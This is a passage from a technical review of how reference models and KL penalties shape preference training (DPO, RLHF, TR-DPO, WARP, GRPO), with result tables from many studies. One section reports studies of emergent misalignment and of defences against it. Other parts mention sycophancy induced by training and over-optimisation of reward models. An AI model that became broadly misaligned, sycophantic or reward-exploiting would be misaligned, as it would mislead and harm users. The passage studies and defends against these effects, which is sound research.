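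RLHF has no such guarantee. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or 6.4 at s = 5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with s. In the example behind this result, nearly everyone values answer C at 1, answer A at 1/s and answer B at 0, while a tiny minority values only B. Most comparisons are between C and either A or B. A and B usually lose, but the minority's votes give B slightly more wins, so the reward model ranks B above A. The policy can't switch to C instead, because the reference model almost never gives C and the limit prevents the policy from making it common. The policy therefore switches almost entirely to B, which hardly anyone values.

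The exponential result is a worst case that requires the compared answers to come from a very different distribution from the reference model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether it holds when the reference model generates those answers. Their distortion measure also compares the trained policy only with other policies inside the limit. If the reference model never gives the answer that everyone wants, a method can have a perfect distortion of 1 and still serve users badly.

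### Protecting a safe model during fine-tuning

The case for staying close to the reference model is strongest when developers have already tested that model and found it safe. Closeness could then help prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, adding the penalty to an ordinary supervised loss.

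The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the training topic. For general questions, lower is better. On the training topic, the percentage measures how well the model learned its narrow task, so a good defence leaves it high. "Safe data" means mixing in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them especially low probability.

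| Training topic | General: no defence | General: KL | General: safe data | On topic: no defence | On topic: KL | On topic: safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment but also blocked much of the narrow learning. However, the model gave far fewer incoherent general answers with the penalty than with the safe data (at most 2.3%, compared with 10.6% to 15.0%).

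How much the penalty hurt performance on harmless tasks depended on how unfamiliar they were. When Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of the arithmetic operators, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model trained with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty applies to all change, so it can block a new rule of arithmetic as well as a new willingness to cause harm. On questions in Faroese, the penalty slightly improved the score, from 41.6% to 44.6%. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. The Faroese gain held up with other random seeds, and the GSM8K figures are averages of three runs. The scores on the redefined operators come from single runs, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

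Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues applied the penalty more narrowly in *Selective Generalization*. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice but measured its divergence from the original model only on about 300 separate examples of good behaviour, which left it freer to change on the medical task. Of the seven defences they tried, this penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere. Adding the 300 examples to the training data didn't help. But the protection may not extend far beyond the examples. In a second experiment, where training on arithmetic made a small Gemma model sycophantic, only examples about the same kind of arithmetic prevented sycophancy there.

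Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

### What singles out this reference model?

The KL penalty discourages moves away from the reference model in either direction. If the reference model is fairly formal, for example, the penalty discourages both more and less formality. Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, defending this requires a reason to think that the existing level is best. Some of the usual reasons for staying close to the reference model meet that requirement better than others.

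Fluency is a good reason to stay close to a competent language model, but not to any particular one. Two supervised runs on different data can produce equally fluent models with different opinions and styles. A developer who would defend whichever one became the reference has a reason to preserve its fluency, but not its opinions.

Coverage is a reason to stay close to a particular model, the one whose answers people compared, because the reward is probably most accurate near it. For InstructGPT that was mostly the reference model, but for the DPO stage of Olmo 3 it was not. Once people have judged answers from a newer policy, the reward may be more accurate near that policy than near the old reference model.

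Safety testing can also give a reason to stay close to a particular model, but only for the behaviour the tests covered. In Kaczér and colleagues' study, the original Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions. That is a good reason to preserve its behaviour on such questions, but not its usual interpretation of a plus sign when a user has redefined the symbol.

If none of these reasons applies, the only reason left to stay close to the reference model is that it came first. That can be a good reason when people rely on a familiar system and changing it would disrupt them. But an SFT checkpoint is usually an intermediate product that no customer has used, so moving away from it disrupts nobody. Favoring its style or opinions then works as a status quo bias, even though no person prefers them.

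## What happens when a different model serves as the reference?

Most developers still use the initial model as the reference. Ettinger and colleagues did so for the DPO stage of Olmo 3, where they tuned the learning rate and the number of preference pairs but not β. Their length-normalised loss follows *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open training recipe. The Tulu team tried three losses, and only this one improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied the same loss to the SFT checkpoints of other open models, including SmolLM3 and Apertus.

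Two papers from November 2026 follow the convention. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed the reference probabilities for OLMo 2 once, from the initial policy, before the first update. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with its frozen SFT version as the reference, and the results show that a policy can move far from a fixed reference. The chosen answers stayed about as likely per token as under the reference, but the tokens of rejected answers became about 1.2 million times less likely on average. That run had only 549 training pairs and an extra term supporting the chosen answers, so policies in other runs may move less.

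### The reference sets the weight of each pair

A different reference changes DPO from the first step. Call a model's log probability for the chosen answer, minus its log probability for the rejected one, its gap on that pair. The influence of a pair on a DPO update is then proportional to

weight = σ( β × (reference model's gap − policy's gap) )

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the reference model as adjusting the weights of the data. When training starts from a copy of the reference, the two gaps are equal and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Suppose instead that the policy's gap is zero on two pairs, while a different reference model has a gap of +20 nats on the first and −20 on the second. With β at 0.1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the first pair has about seven times as much influence. Its weight stays above 0.5 until the policy's gap on that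 pair reaches 20 nats.

### A stronger reference for two 7B models

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu and colleagues tested other references on two SFT models of about 7 billion parameters: the Mistral model behind Zephyr, and Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2. They trained both on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs for three passes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The stronger references were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct.

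The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2. Before DPO, the Mistral model scored 7.57 and Tulu 2 scored 8.50. A dash marks a combination with no reported result, and "failed" means the model's output degenerated.

| β | Mistral, itself as reference | Mistral, Mistral v0.2 | Mistral, Llama 3 | Tulu 2, itself as reference | Tulu 2, Mistral v0.2 | Tulu 2, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
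| 10 | – | 18.74 | 13.29 | – | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | – | 20.25 | 9.59 | – | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 9.38 | failed | 10.31 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | – | – | 9.96 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | – | – | 10.46 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 | 7.86 | failed | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | failed | failed | 3.29 |

With the usual reference, the common setting of β = 0.1 was too strict for both models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also did best at 0.02. But the useful range was narrow. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered the Mistral model's score by almost 4 points, even though its ranking accuracy kept rising, from 60.5% to 70.4%. Liu and colleagues trace the instability to a small set of tokens whose probabilities changed enormously. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell the most, which made the answers longer.

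A single β may also suit some pairs better than others. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reference fixed and adjusts β for each pair. The method combines the outputs of the policy and the reference to estimate how the policy would behave under a slightly smaller or larger β, then uses whichever value separates the chosen answer from the rejected one more clearly. With instruction-tuned models, it beat ordinary DPO and most of its variants on general chat benchmarks.

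Changing the reference made a bigger difference than tuning β, at least for the Mistral model. Using Mistral v0.2 as the reference raised that model's best score from 16.25 to 20.25, while using the much stronger Llama 3 lowered it to 15.37. Tulu 2 improved slightly with Llama 3 as the reference, but with Mistral v0.2 it ended up worse than before training. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 belongs to the same family as Llama 3.

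This explanation fits all four pairings, but the researchers suggested it after seeing the results. Llama 3 is also only distantly related to Tulu 2, with a different tokenizer and ten times as many parameters. The researchers chose β for each pairing by its score on the test itself, so Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points could be noise.

Another possible explanation for the best result is that training may mainly have pulled the policy towards its reference, since Mistral v0.2 itself scored 20.55, almost the same as the model trained against it. The results at large β support this. When β is 10, a pair has a weight of nearly 1 if the policy's gap is 1 nat below the reference's, but only about 0.00005 if it is 1 nat above. Training then does little except bring the policy's gap up to the reference's wherever it is lower, yet it still raised the score from 7.57 to 18.74.

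The labels matter even in this case, because they determine which answer in each pair training favors. But much of the improvement probably came from information in the reference model about how much better one answer is than another. A run with shuffled labels would help separate the two sources. If its score still approached 20, most of the improvement would be due to the reference model.

A pull towards the reference can't be the whole explanation either, because Llama 3 scored 34.40 and the Mistral model trained with it as the reference came nowhere near that score. The two explanations work best together. A strong reference can supply a better target, but the policy has to be able to follow it, and a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to reproduce the gaps of a larger model from another family.

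### A reference trained on the same preferences

One way to get a compatible reference is to train it from the initial model. Liu and colleagues used their best DPO-trained Mistral model, which scored 16.24, as the reference for a new run from the original SFT weights. The new model scored 16.75, a difference of about four questions on a test of roughly 800.

Pan, Shen and colleagues developed this idea into a method. They first train the SFT model with DPO or the reference-free SimPO and use the result as the guiding reference. They then return to the SFT weights and run DPO against this guide on the same pairs. If the guide learned to favour a pair's chosen answer strongly in the first run, it has a large gap on that pair and gives it a high weight. A pair that it failed to learn gets a lower weight. As with KTO, this may filter out wrong labels, but it may also neglect correct examples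 that are difficult.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The "Base" models first went through SFT on a public chat dataset, and the "Instruct" models trained on pairs sampled from their own answers.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Second run, DPO guide | SimPO | Second run, SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 6.1 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 19.0 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
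| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 18.6 | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 31.2 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The second run scored higher than its own guide in all eight cases, by 2.5 points on average, so it did more than copy the guide. It also scored higher in seven of the eight cases on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because two passes of ordinary DPO brought the Llama Instruct model to only 35.2, while one pass to make the guide and a second pass using it brought the model to 39.3.

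Nor does the exact optimum of the objective. If the first run reached its optimum, the guide would be the SFT model reweighted by exp(r/β₁), where β₁ is the first run's setting. Reweighting the guide again with β₂ gives a policy proportional to

SFT model's probability × exp( r × (1/β₁ + 1/β₂) )

This is also the target of ordinary DPO with a smaller β. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the best settings were 0.01 for the first run and 0.05 for the second, equivalent to a single β of about 0.008. Pan, Shen and colleagues had tried values down to 0.005 in ordinary DPO and found 0.01 best. Ordinary DPO could therefore use a looser penalty without the guide, so the advantage more likely comes from how the weights steer training before it reaches any optimum.

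Another test trained Qwen2.5 3B on two random halves of UltraFeedback. On the first half, DPO scored 11.6 with the SFT reference, 13.9 with a guide trained on that half and 12.9 with a guide trained on the other. On the second half, the scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8. Pan, Shen and colleagues conclude that a guide works best on pairs it was trained on. The order of the scores is consistent with this, but DPO with the SFT reference differed by 2.3 points between the two halves, almost as much as the method's average gain. The eight consistent improvements are therefore better evidence than any single comparison.

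In both studies, a better reference worked best with a larger β. Pan, Shen and colleagues usually needed a β of 0.05 to 0.2 with a guide, compared with 0.005 to 0.05 without one, and Liu and colleagues' best setting rose from 0.01 to 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which limits improvement less when the reference already contains the desired change.

### A reference that rarely gives the wanted answer

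A reference can also be too narrow. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Sungmin Cha and Kyunghyun Cho examine a common way to build small models, which is to train a small model on a large model's outputs (distillation) and then apply preference training to it. Distillation tends to keep common behaviours and drop rare ones, so the distilled model is a poor reference if people want one of the rare behaviours.

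Cha and Cho identify two problems. First, a policy that stays near such a reference rarely produces the wanted answer, so training has few chances to reward it. Second, when the answer does appear, the penalty counts against it. If the policy makes an answer 100 million times more likely than the reference does, the log ratio is 18.4 nats. In their PPO experiment with language models, β was 0.7, so the penalty for such an answer would be 0.7 × 18.4, or about 12.9, which is more than the maximum reward of about 8.5.

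Some researchers argue that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference gives the chosen answer a very low probability. Their calculation assumes that the policy already gives the two answers about equal probability. When training starts from a copy of the reference, the weight on the pair's gradient is 0.5, however unlikely the chosen answer is. The gradient can still vanish later in training. If the reference's log-probability for the chosen answer is 20 nats below that for the rejected answer and β is 0.7, the weight falls below 0.1% once the policy has closed half the gap. Training on the pair then almost stops while the policy still strongly favours the rejected answer.

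One toy experiment replaces text with points on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, and the reward favours one of them. A broad model with six clusters represents the original model, and a distilled model has three or four. Before any preference training, the broad model placed more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model did. Over 20 runs per setting, preference training followed by distillation gave higher rewards than the reverse order under PPO, GRPO and DPO. Training the distilled model for longer did not make up the difference.

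The language-model experiment is less convincing. Cha and Cho trained a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model on text from a 1.7-billion-parameter one, then distilled it into a 135-million-parameter one. Aligning the 360-million model before distilling it gave higher rewards than aligning the 135-million model directly, with both PPO and DPO, averaged over three runs. But the two approaches differed in the size and starting weights of the model being aligned, as well as in the reference. Training the small model with the larger one as its reference would have isolated the reference's effect.

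The target also wasn't a rare behaviour, because the reward measured how likely a text was under a third model. Cha and Cho had distilled that model from the 360-million-parameter model at a low temperature, which favours the original model's most common outputs. Every text began from the same prompt, "The". The experiment supports aligning before distilling in this setting, but the evidence that a narrow reference blocks rare, desirable behaviour comes mainly from the toy example.

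### Several references at once

If one reference lacks something, a developer might add others. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the KL penalty with a weighted average of the penalties for several models. This sounds like a new objective, but it reduces to the old one. With weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to one,

α₁ log(π/ref₁) + α₂ log(π/ref₂) = log( π / (ref₁^α₁ × ref₂^α₂) )

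The two references therefore act as a single reference, which is their weighted geometric mean rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. If the two models have equal weights and their odds of giving A over B are 4:1 and 1:1, the combined odds are 2:1. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives this exact solution.

Le and colleagues had instead optimised a simpler lower bound on the objective, which leads to a weighted harmonic mean. The harmonic mean stays much closer than the geometric mean to the lower of two probabilities. If one reference gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it one in a million, the geometric mean is about 0.0007 and the harmonic mean about 0.000002, before rescaling. A very low probability from one reference can therefore nearly rule out an answer that the other gives half the time.

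References from different families also caused problems here, because their log probabilities for the same text can differ by hundreds of nats. Le and colleagues limit how far each extra reference's log probability can differ from the initial model's. On one small dataset, a Llama 2 model with Mistral as its second reference reached 61% preference accuracy with a suitable limit and 45% without one, compared with 54% for ordinary DPO. These figures measure whether the log-ratio reward ranks held-out pairs correctly, so the extra reference affects the measurement as well as the training. Benchmark scores avoid this problem. On six language tests, using three references raised the average by 1.0 to 1.3 points over DPO for three 7-billion-parameter models.

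A larger comparison found little benefit from combining references. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with seven references of up to 14 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, only one combination did better than the single references, and not by a clear margin. On a safety dataset, ordinary DPO with any one of six references beat every method of combining references. The exception was Phi-3-Medium, the largest of the seven, which was often confident about the wrong answer. Le and colleagues' weighting rule is vulnerable to this kind of model because it gives more influence to references with large gaps, whether or not they favour the right answer.

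Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the reference mainly checks grammar and coherence, and that the model learns mostly from the preference pairs. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, but the two studies measured different things. Wu and Echarghaoui tested which of two existing answers the model assigned a higher likelihood per token, and didn't judge any answers it wrote. Their references also ranked pairs about equally well, apart from Phi-3. They trained on 5,000 pairs without fully tuning β, which leaves open whether a much better reference would have improved the model's writing.

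### Are the chosen answers better than the model's own?

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) compare the usual reference with the training data instead of with another reference. Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own answers usually deserve 9. Every label is correct, but making the chosen answers more likely could make the model worse. This is a realistic risk, because about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

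DPO doesn't control whether the chosen answer gains or loses probability, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offer two losses that do. With R as the log-ratio reward, the first is

loss = −σ( R(chosen) ) + σ( R(rejected) )

Each term in the first loss compares the probability that the trained model gives one answer with the probability that the reference model gives the same answer. The gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability above its reference value and the rejected answer's below, and weakens as either probability moves away from that value. This loss suits data that are better than the model's own outputs. The second loss suits data that are worse, and lowers the probability of both answers while widening the gap between them.

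One study tested five training objectives on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, and one of the anchored losses did best on every dataset. The best model gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose model rankings closely match human rankings, and closed 45% of the gap with GPT-4 Turbo. The data contributed more to this gain than the loss did. The best dataset paired the model's own answers with versions that GPT-4 Turbo had lightly revised, so the answers in each pair differed in little besides quality.

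Two models can therefore need opposite treatment of the same dataset's chosen answers. UltraFeedback's chosen answers are probably better than most of what Liu and colleagues' Mistral model wrote before DPO, and worse than much of what Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes. Before training, a developer can find out which case applies by having a judge compare the chosen answers with new ones from the initial model.

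## What happens when the reference is updated during training?

A developer can also replace the reference model while training is under way. A hard update, or reference reset, copies the policy's current weights into the reference model every τ steps. A soft update blends the two sets of weights after each step:

new reference weights = α × policy weights + (1 − α) × old reference weights

The original weights still make up 37% of the reference after 100 steps with α at 0.01, but only 1% after five steps with α at 0.6.

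Updating the reference changes what the log-ratio reward measures. Resetting it to the current policy makes every log-ratio zero, so whatever the policy has already learned becomes part of the baseline. The reward then measures only changes made since the reset.

### The same target in smaller steps

Suppose the reward stays fixed and each round of training reaches the exact optimum of the standard objective. The first round produces a policy proportional to ref × exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the second round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. After K rounds the policy is proportional to

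ref × exp(r/β) × exp(r/β) × … = ref × exp(K × r/β)

Suppose training runs for K rounds with the same reward and penalty weight β, and the reference is reset to the newly trained model after each round. If every round reaches its optimum, the final model is the same as the optimum of a single round with the original reference and a penalty weight of β/K. Resets therefore act like a gradual reduction of β.

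In the earlier example, 70% of raters prefer A to B, and the reference model gives A 20% of the time. With β at 1, the policy gives A 37% of the time after one round, 58% after two, 76% after three and 99.9% after ten. The raters' preferences haven't changed, but each round counts their votes again. In the Bayesian reading of the objective, running ten rounds is like updating ten times on the same piece of evidence.

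So a fixed reference with a smaller β can reach any optimum that resetting the reference can. If updating the reference still beats a well-tuned fixed one, the reason may be that training stops short of the optimum and smaller steps may be easier to carry out, or that the data changed between rounds.

### Updating the reference on a fixed dataset

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of update on DPO, KTO and IPO (the loss that aims for a fixed margin between two answers) without changing the data. They call the DPO version TR-DPO, for "trust region".

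Gorbatovski and colleagues' argument for updating the reference concerns the curvature of the DPO loss. Part of that curvature is proportional to σ(m) × (1 − σ(m)), where m is the margin on a pair. This product is 0.25 when the margin is zero, but only 0.007 when it is 5. They suspect that once the chosen answers start losing probability, a nearly flat loss makes the decline hard to reverse. Resetting the reference returns the margin to zero and restores the curvature.

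The restored gradient still acts only on the difference between the two answers, so the chosen answer's probability may not recover. The gradient also gives the same weight to pairs the policy has already learned as to pairs it hasn't. But some evidence supports the hypothesis. In a toy problem with nine possible sequences, DPO moved probability to sequences outside the training pair, and TR-DPO reduced their probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared two versions of Pythia 2.8B at about the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Both the chosen and the rejected answers were more probable under TR-DPO, which suggests that less probability had moved to other text.

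The best-known results come from summarising Reddit posts. For each method, GPT-4 compared 500 summaries from the version with an updated reference against those from the version with a fixed reference. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Soft updates used α = 0.6, and hard updates used τ = 512.

| Model | DPO, soft | DPO, hard | IPO, soft | IPO, hard | KTO, soft | KTO, hard |
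|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | +4.6 | +5.4 | −2.2 | +1.2 | +4.0 | +6.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −7.8 | +8.4 | −9.0 | +14.3 | +6.8 | +15.0 |
| Pythia 12B | −1.2 | −3.6 | −9.0 | +9.2 | +0.2 | +16.6 |

The paper highlights gains of 8.4, 14.3 and 15 points for hard updates at 6.9 billion parameters. The other results are less favourable, and soft updates did worse than the fixed reference in five of nine comparisons. With 500 summaries, the 8.4-point gain is only about twice its standard error.

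The larger gains are also hard to explain from the published training settings. One pass over the 73,396 summary pairs in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps. A reset every 512 steps would happen only once, about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate was already low. Either the runs were longer than those settings imply, or something other than the reset contributed to the gains.

The experiments with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models updated the reference more often, using α = 0.8 or τ = 32. This table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

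| Starting model and method | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base, IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base, KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruct, KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

Resets act like a smaller β, so a fair comparison needs a well-chosen β for the fixed-reference runs. For Llama 3, Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the setup of an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues and took the fixed-reference scores from it. They tried eight values of α and five of τ on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and the table uses the values that worked best there for DPO and IPO with the Base model. Some of the advantage of updating the reference may therefore come from tuning on the same benchmark used for the comparison.

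The comparison on Pythia 2.8B is fairer because it varied β both for methods with a fixed reference and for methods that update it. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low KL divergence from the SFT model, the methods scored about the same. As divergence grew, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference, and the methods that update the reference reached a higher peak. This is the best evidence in the paper that lowering β does not fully substitute for updating the reference, although it comes from a small model and a single AI judge.

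Badly chosen update settings can make the trained model much worse. On Anthropic's dialogue data, KTO with the reference reset every 64 steps won 2.6% of comparisons with ordinary KTO and lost 88%. With a reset every 512 steps, it won 40.4% and lost 33.6%, but with a reset every 1,024 steps, it lost 79%. Updating the reference also means that DPO can no longer reuse stored reference probabilities.

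### New answers and moving averages

The case for resets is stronger when the data also change. In iterative DPO, the developer samples new answers from the current policy, has people or a reward model compare them, trains on the resulting pairs, and repeats. Later rounds then add information about answers the current policy gives, instead of reusing old comparisons.

A model can be trained on newly generated answers without updating the reference. Online DPO, for example, compares new answers but usually keeps the original reference model. If an experiment introduces both new answers and an updated reference, we can't tell which one helped. In the Humanline experiments, frequently copying the current model into the reference improved results even with old data, so new answers are not the only possible source of a gain.

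In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) compared a fixed reference with a moving average of the policy. They trained Google's Gemma 7B on answers it generated during training, using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes an answer more likely in proportion to its reward. With the SFT model as a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 when the KL penalty strength β was 0.1, and at about −0.46 when β was 0.01. With no penalty, the KL divergence from the SFT model reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. The moving reference, with β at 0.1, gave the best trade-off between reward and divergence.

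That comparison includes a smaller β, so it suggests that the moving reference did more than loosen the penalty. But its measure of success was the training reward, which Ramé and colleagues warn is accurate only near the SFT model. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, on a scale where a slightly better answer scores 0.5, the model trained with the moving reference averaged 0.07 and Google's existing Gemma 1.1 averaged 0.08.

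The full WARP method also merges the weights of two separately trained policies, then moves only 30% of the way from that round's starting weights to the merged weights. The result becomes the starting point for the next round. The score against Mixtral rose from 0.13 after one round to 0.18 after three, then was 0.16 after four and 0.17 after five.

A moving reference limits how fast the policy moves, whereas a fixed one limits how far it travels. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) analyses a policy under a steady reward gradient and a penalty that pulls it towards a moving average of its own past weights. The paper's equations imply that the gap between the policy and the average settles at a constant size, and that both then keep moving. With a fixed reference, the pull grows until it balances the reward gradient, and the policy stops. If the learning rate or β is too large, the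 pull overshoots and the gap oscillates or grows without limit.

### How a fixed reference can lose the best answers

In November 2026, a theoretical paper gave a more precise reason why smaller steps might be easier. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study coverage, which they define as the average over prompts of

1 / (the model's probability of giving an answer with the highest possible reward)

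If a model gives a best answer 10% of the time, its coverage is 10, which is also the average number of samples needed to get a best answer. Lower coverage is better.

REINFORCE can provably make the best answer extremely rare even as the average reward rises at every step. In the cases constructed for the proof, the initial model's coverage (lower is better) is at most 6, but the policy's coverage rises as high as exp(constant/√ε) before the policy settles within ε of the highest reward. Training then almost stops, because the policy hardly ever gives the answer it needs to learn from. The result holds even with exact gradients, with or without a KL penalty towards the initial model.

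A small example shows how reward and coverage can move in opposite directions. The best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%. A good answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50%, and hundreds of worthless answers share the other 40%. The average reward is 0.55. REINFORCE changes each answer's logit (the score that determines its probability) in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

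This is 0.045 for the best answer but 0.175 for the good one, because the policy gives the good answer more often. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step raises the probability of the good answer to 50.8% and lowers that of the best answer to 9.9%. The average reward still rises, to about 0.557.

A fixed reference can't easily keep the best answer from becoming rare during training. For the policy to get close to the highest reward, β has to be small, and a small penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best answer has become very rare. If the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, β can stay large. In the example, a full round at β = 1 multiplies the best answer's weight by e and the good answer's by e^0.9. The best answer rises from 10% to 14.3% in the first round and reaches 97% after 50. A single round at β = 0.02 has the same optimum as those 50 rounds,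 but gradient steps towards it may first make the best answer much rarer.

Huang and colleagues prove that this works even if the rounds are slightly inexact. With C as the initial model's coverage, the average reward after K rounds falls short of the highest possible reward by at most

β × log(2C) / K

For most prompts, every policy during training also gives a best answer at least half as often as the initial model did. With β = 1, C = 10 and 100 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.03, but the proof requires each round to end within about 0.00000003 nats of its optimum. That accuracy is sufficient but not necessary, and it is far from current practice. Huang and colleagues note that developers often take only one to four gradient steps on a batch of answers.

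The strongest guarantees also apply to a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features and treats each answer as a single unit. More importantly for preference training, the theory takes the reward as given. If developers estimate the reward from preference pairs, the highest-scoring answer may be one that the reward model overrates. Resets would help the policy reach that answer too, which could lead to over-optimisation.

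### GRPO and reset recipes for reasoning

The assumption of a given reward fits mathematics and programming better, because a program can check the answers. Many developers train on such tasks with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt from the policy and gives each one an advantage:

(reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

GRPO then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, using PPO's clipping to limit each update. Suppose correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Once the model gets 12 of 16 right, these advantages become about +0.6 and −1.7. If all 16 answers have the same reward, the prompt provides no signal.

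The group average is a reward baseline that adapts with every batch. Some GRPO recipes also include a KL penalty towards a reference model.

At NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way in a sequence of eight runs. They found that the KL penalty could come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. This is surprising, because β was only 0.0001. Their formula for estimating the divergence offers a possible explanation. With w as the reference probability divided by the policy probability, the estimate is

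w − log w − 1

If the policy samples a token that is 20,000 times more likely under the reference model than under the policy, the estimate is about 20,000 and the penalty is 2, twice the reward for a correct answer in mathematics. Such tokens are rare, but a few could have a large effect.

When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the NVIDIA team copied the policy into the reference model and cleared the optimizer's record of past gradients. Continuing the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop on programming problems, while after a reset the model kept improving with the same settings. This is the paper's cleanest comparison, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of clearing the optimizer. Later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of answers per prompt or the maximum answer length. The final model's gains over its starting point,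 including 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding, therefore can't be attributed to the reference updates alone.

Huang and colleagues also count the training procedures for DeepSeek's models and for Kimi K1.5 and K2 among those that reset the reference. Kimi's objective fits the log-ratio between the new policy and the previous one to each answer's reward minus an average reward, so the previous policy acts as the reference even without an explicit KL penalty.

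Zhang and Ba added a moving-average reference to GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model that could use a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. Their method also used a new way to estimate the KL divergence, so these results don't show how much each change contributed.

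### Small steps and large drift

People's reference points move too. Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2008), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, asked people what share price would now please or disappoint them as much as an earlier change in price had. They used the answers to calculate how far each person's reference point had moved. It moved further after a gain than after a loss of the same size, and experiments with real money showed the same asymmetry.

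A hard reset copies the whole current policy into the reference, including changes for the worse and changes that no reward measured. If the policy has become more sycophantic since the last reset, the new reference is just as sycophantic. The KL penalty, which previously discouraged this change, then discourages undoing it.

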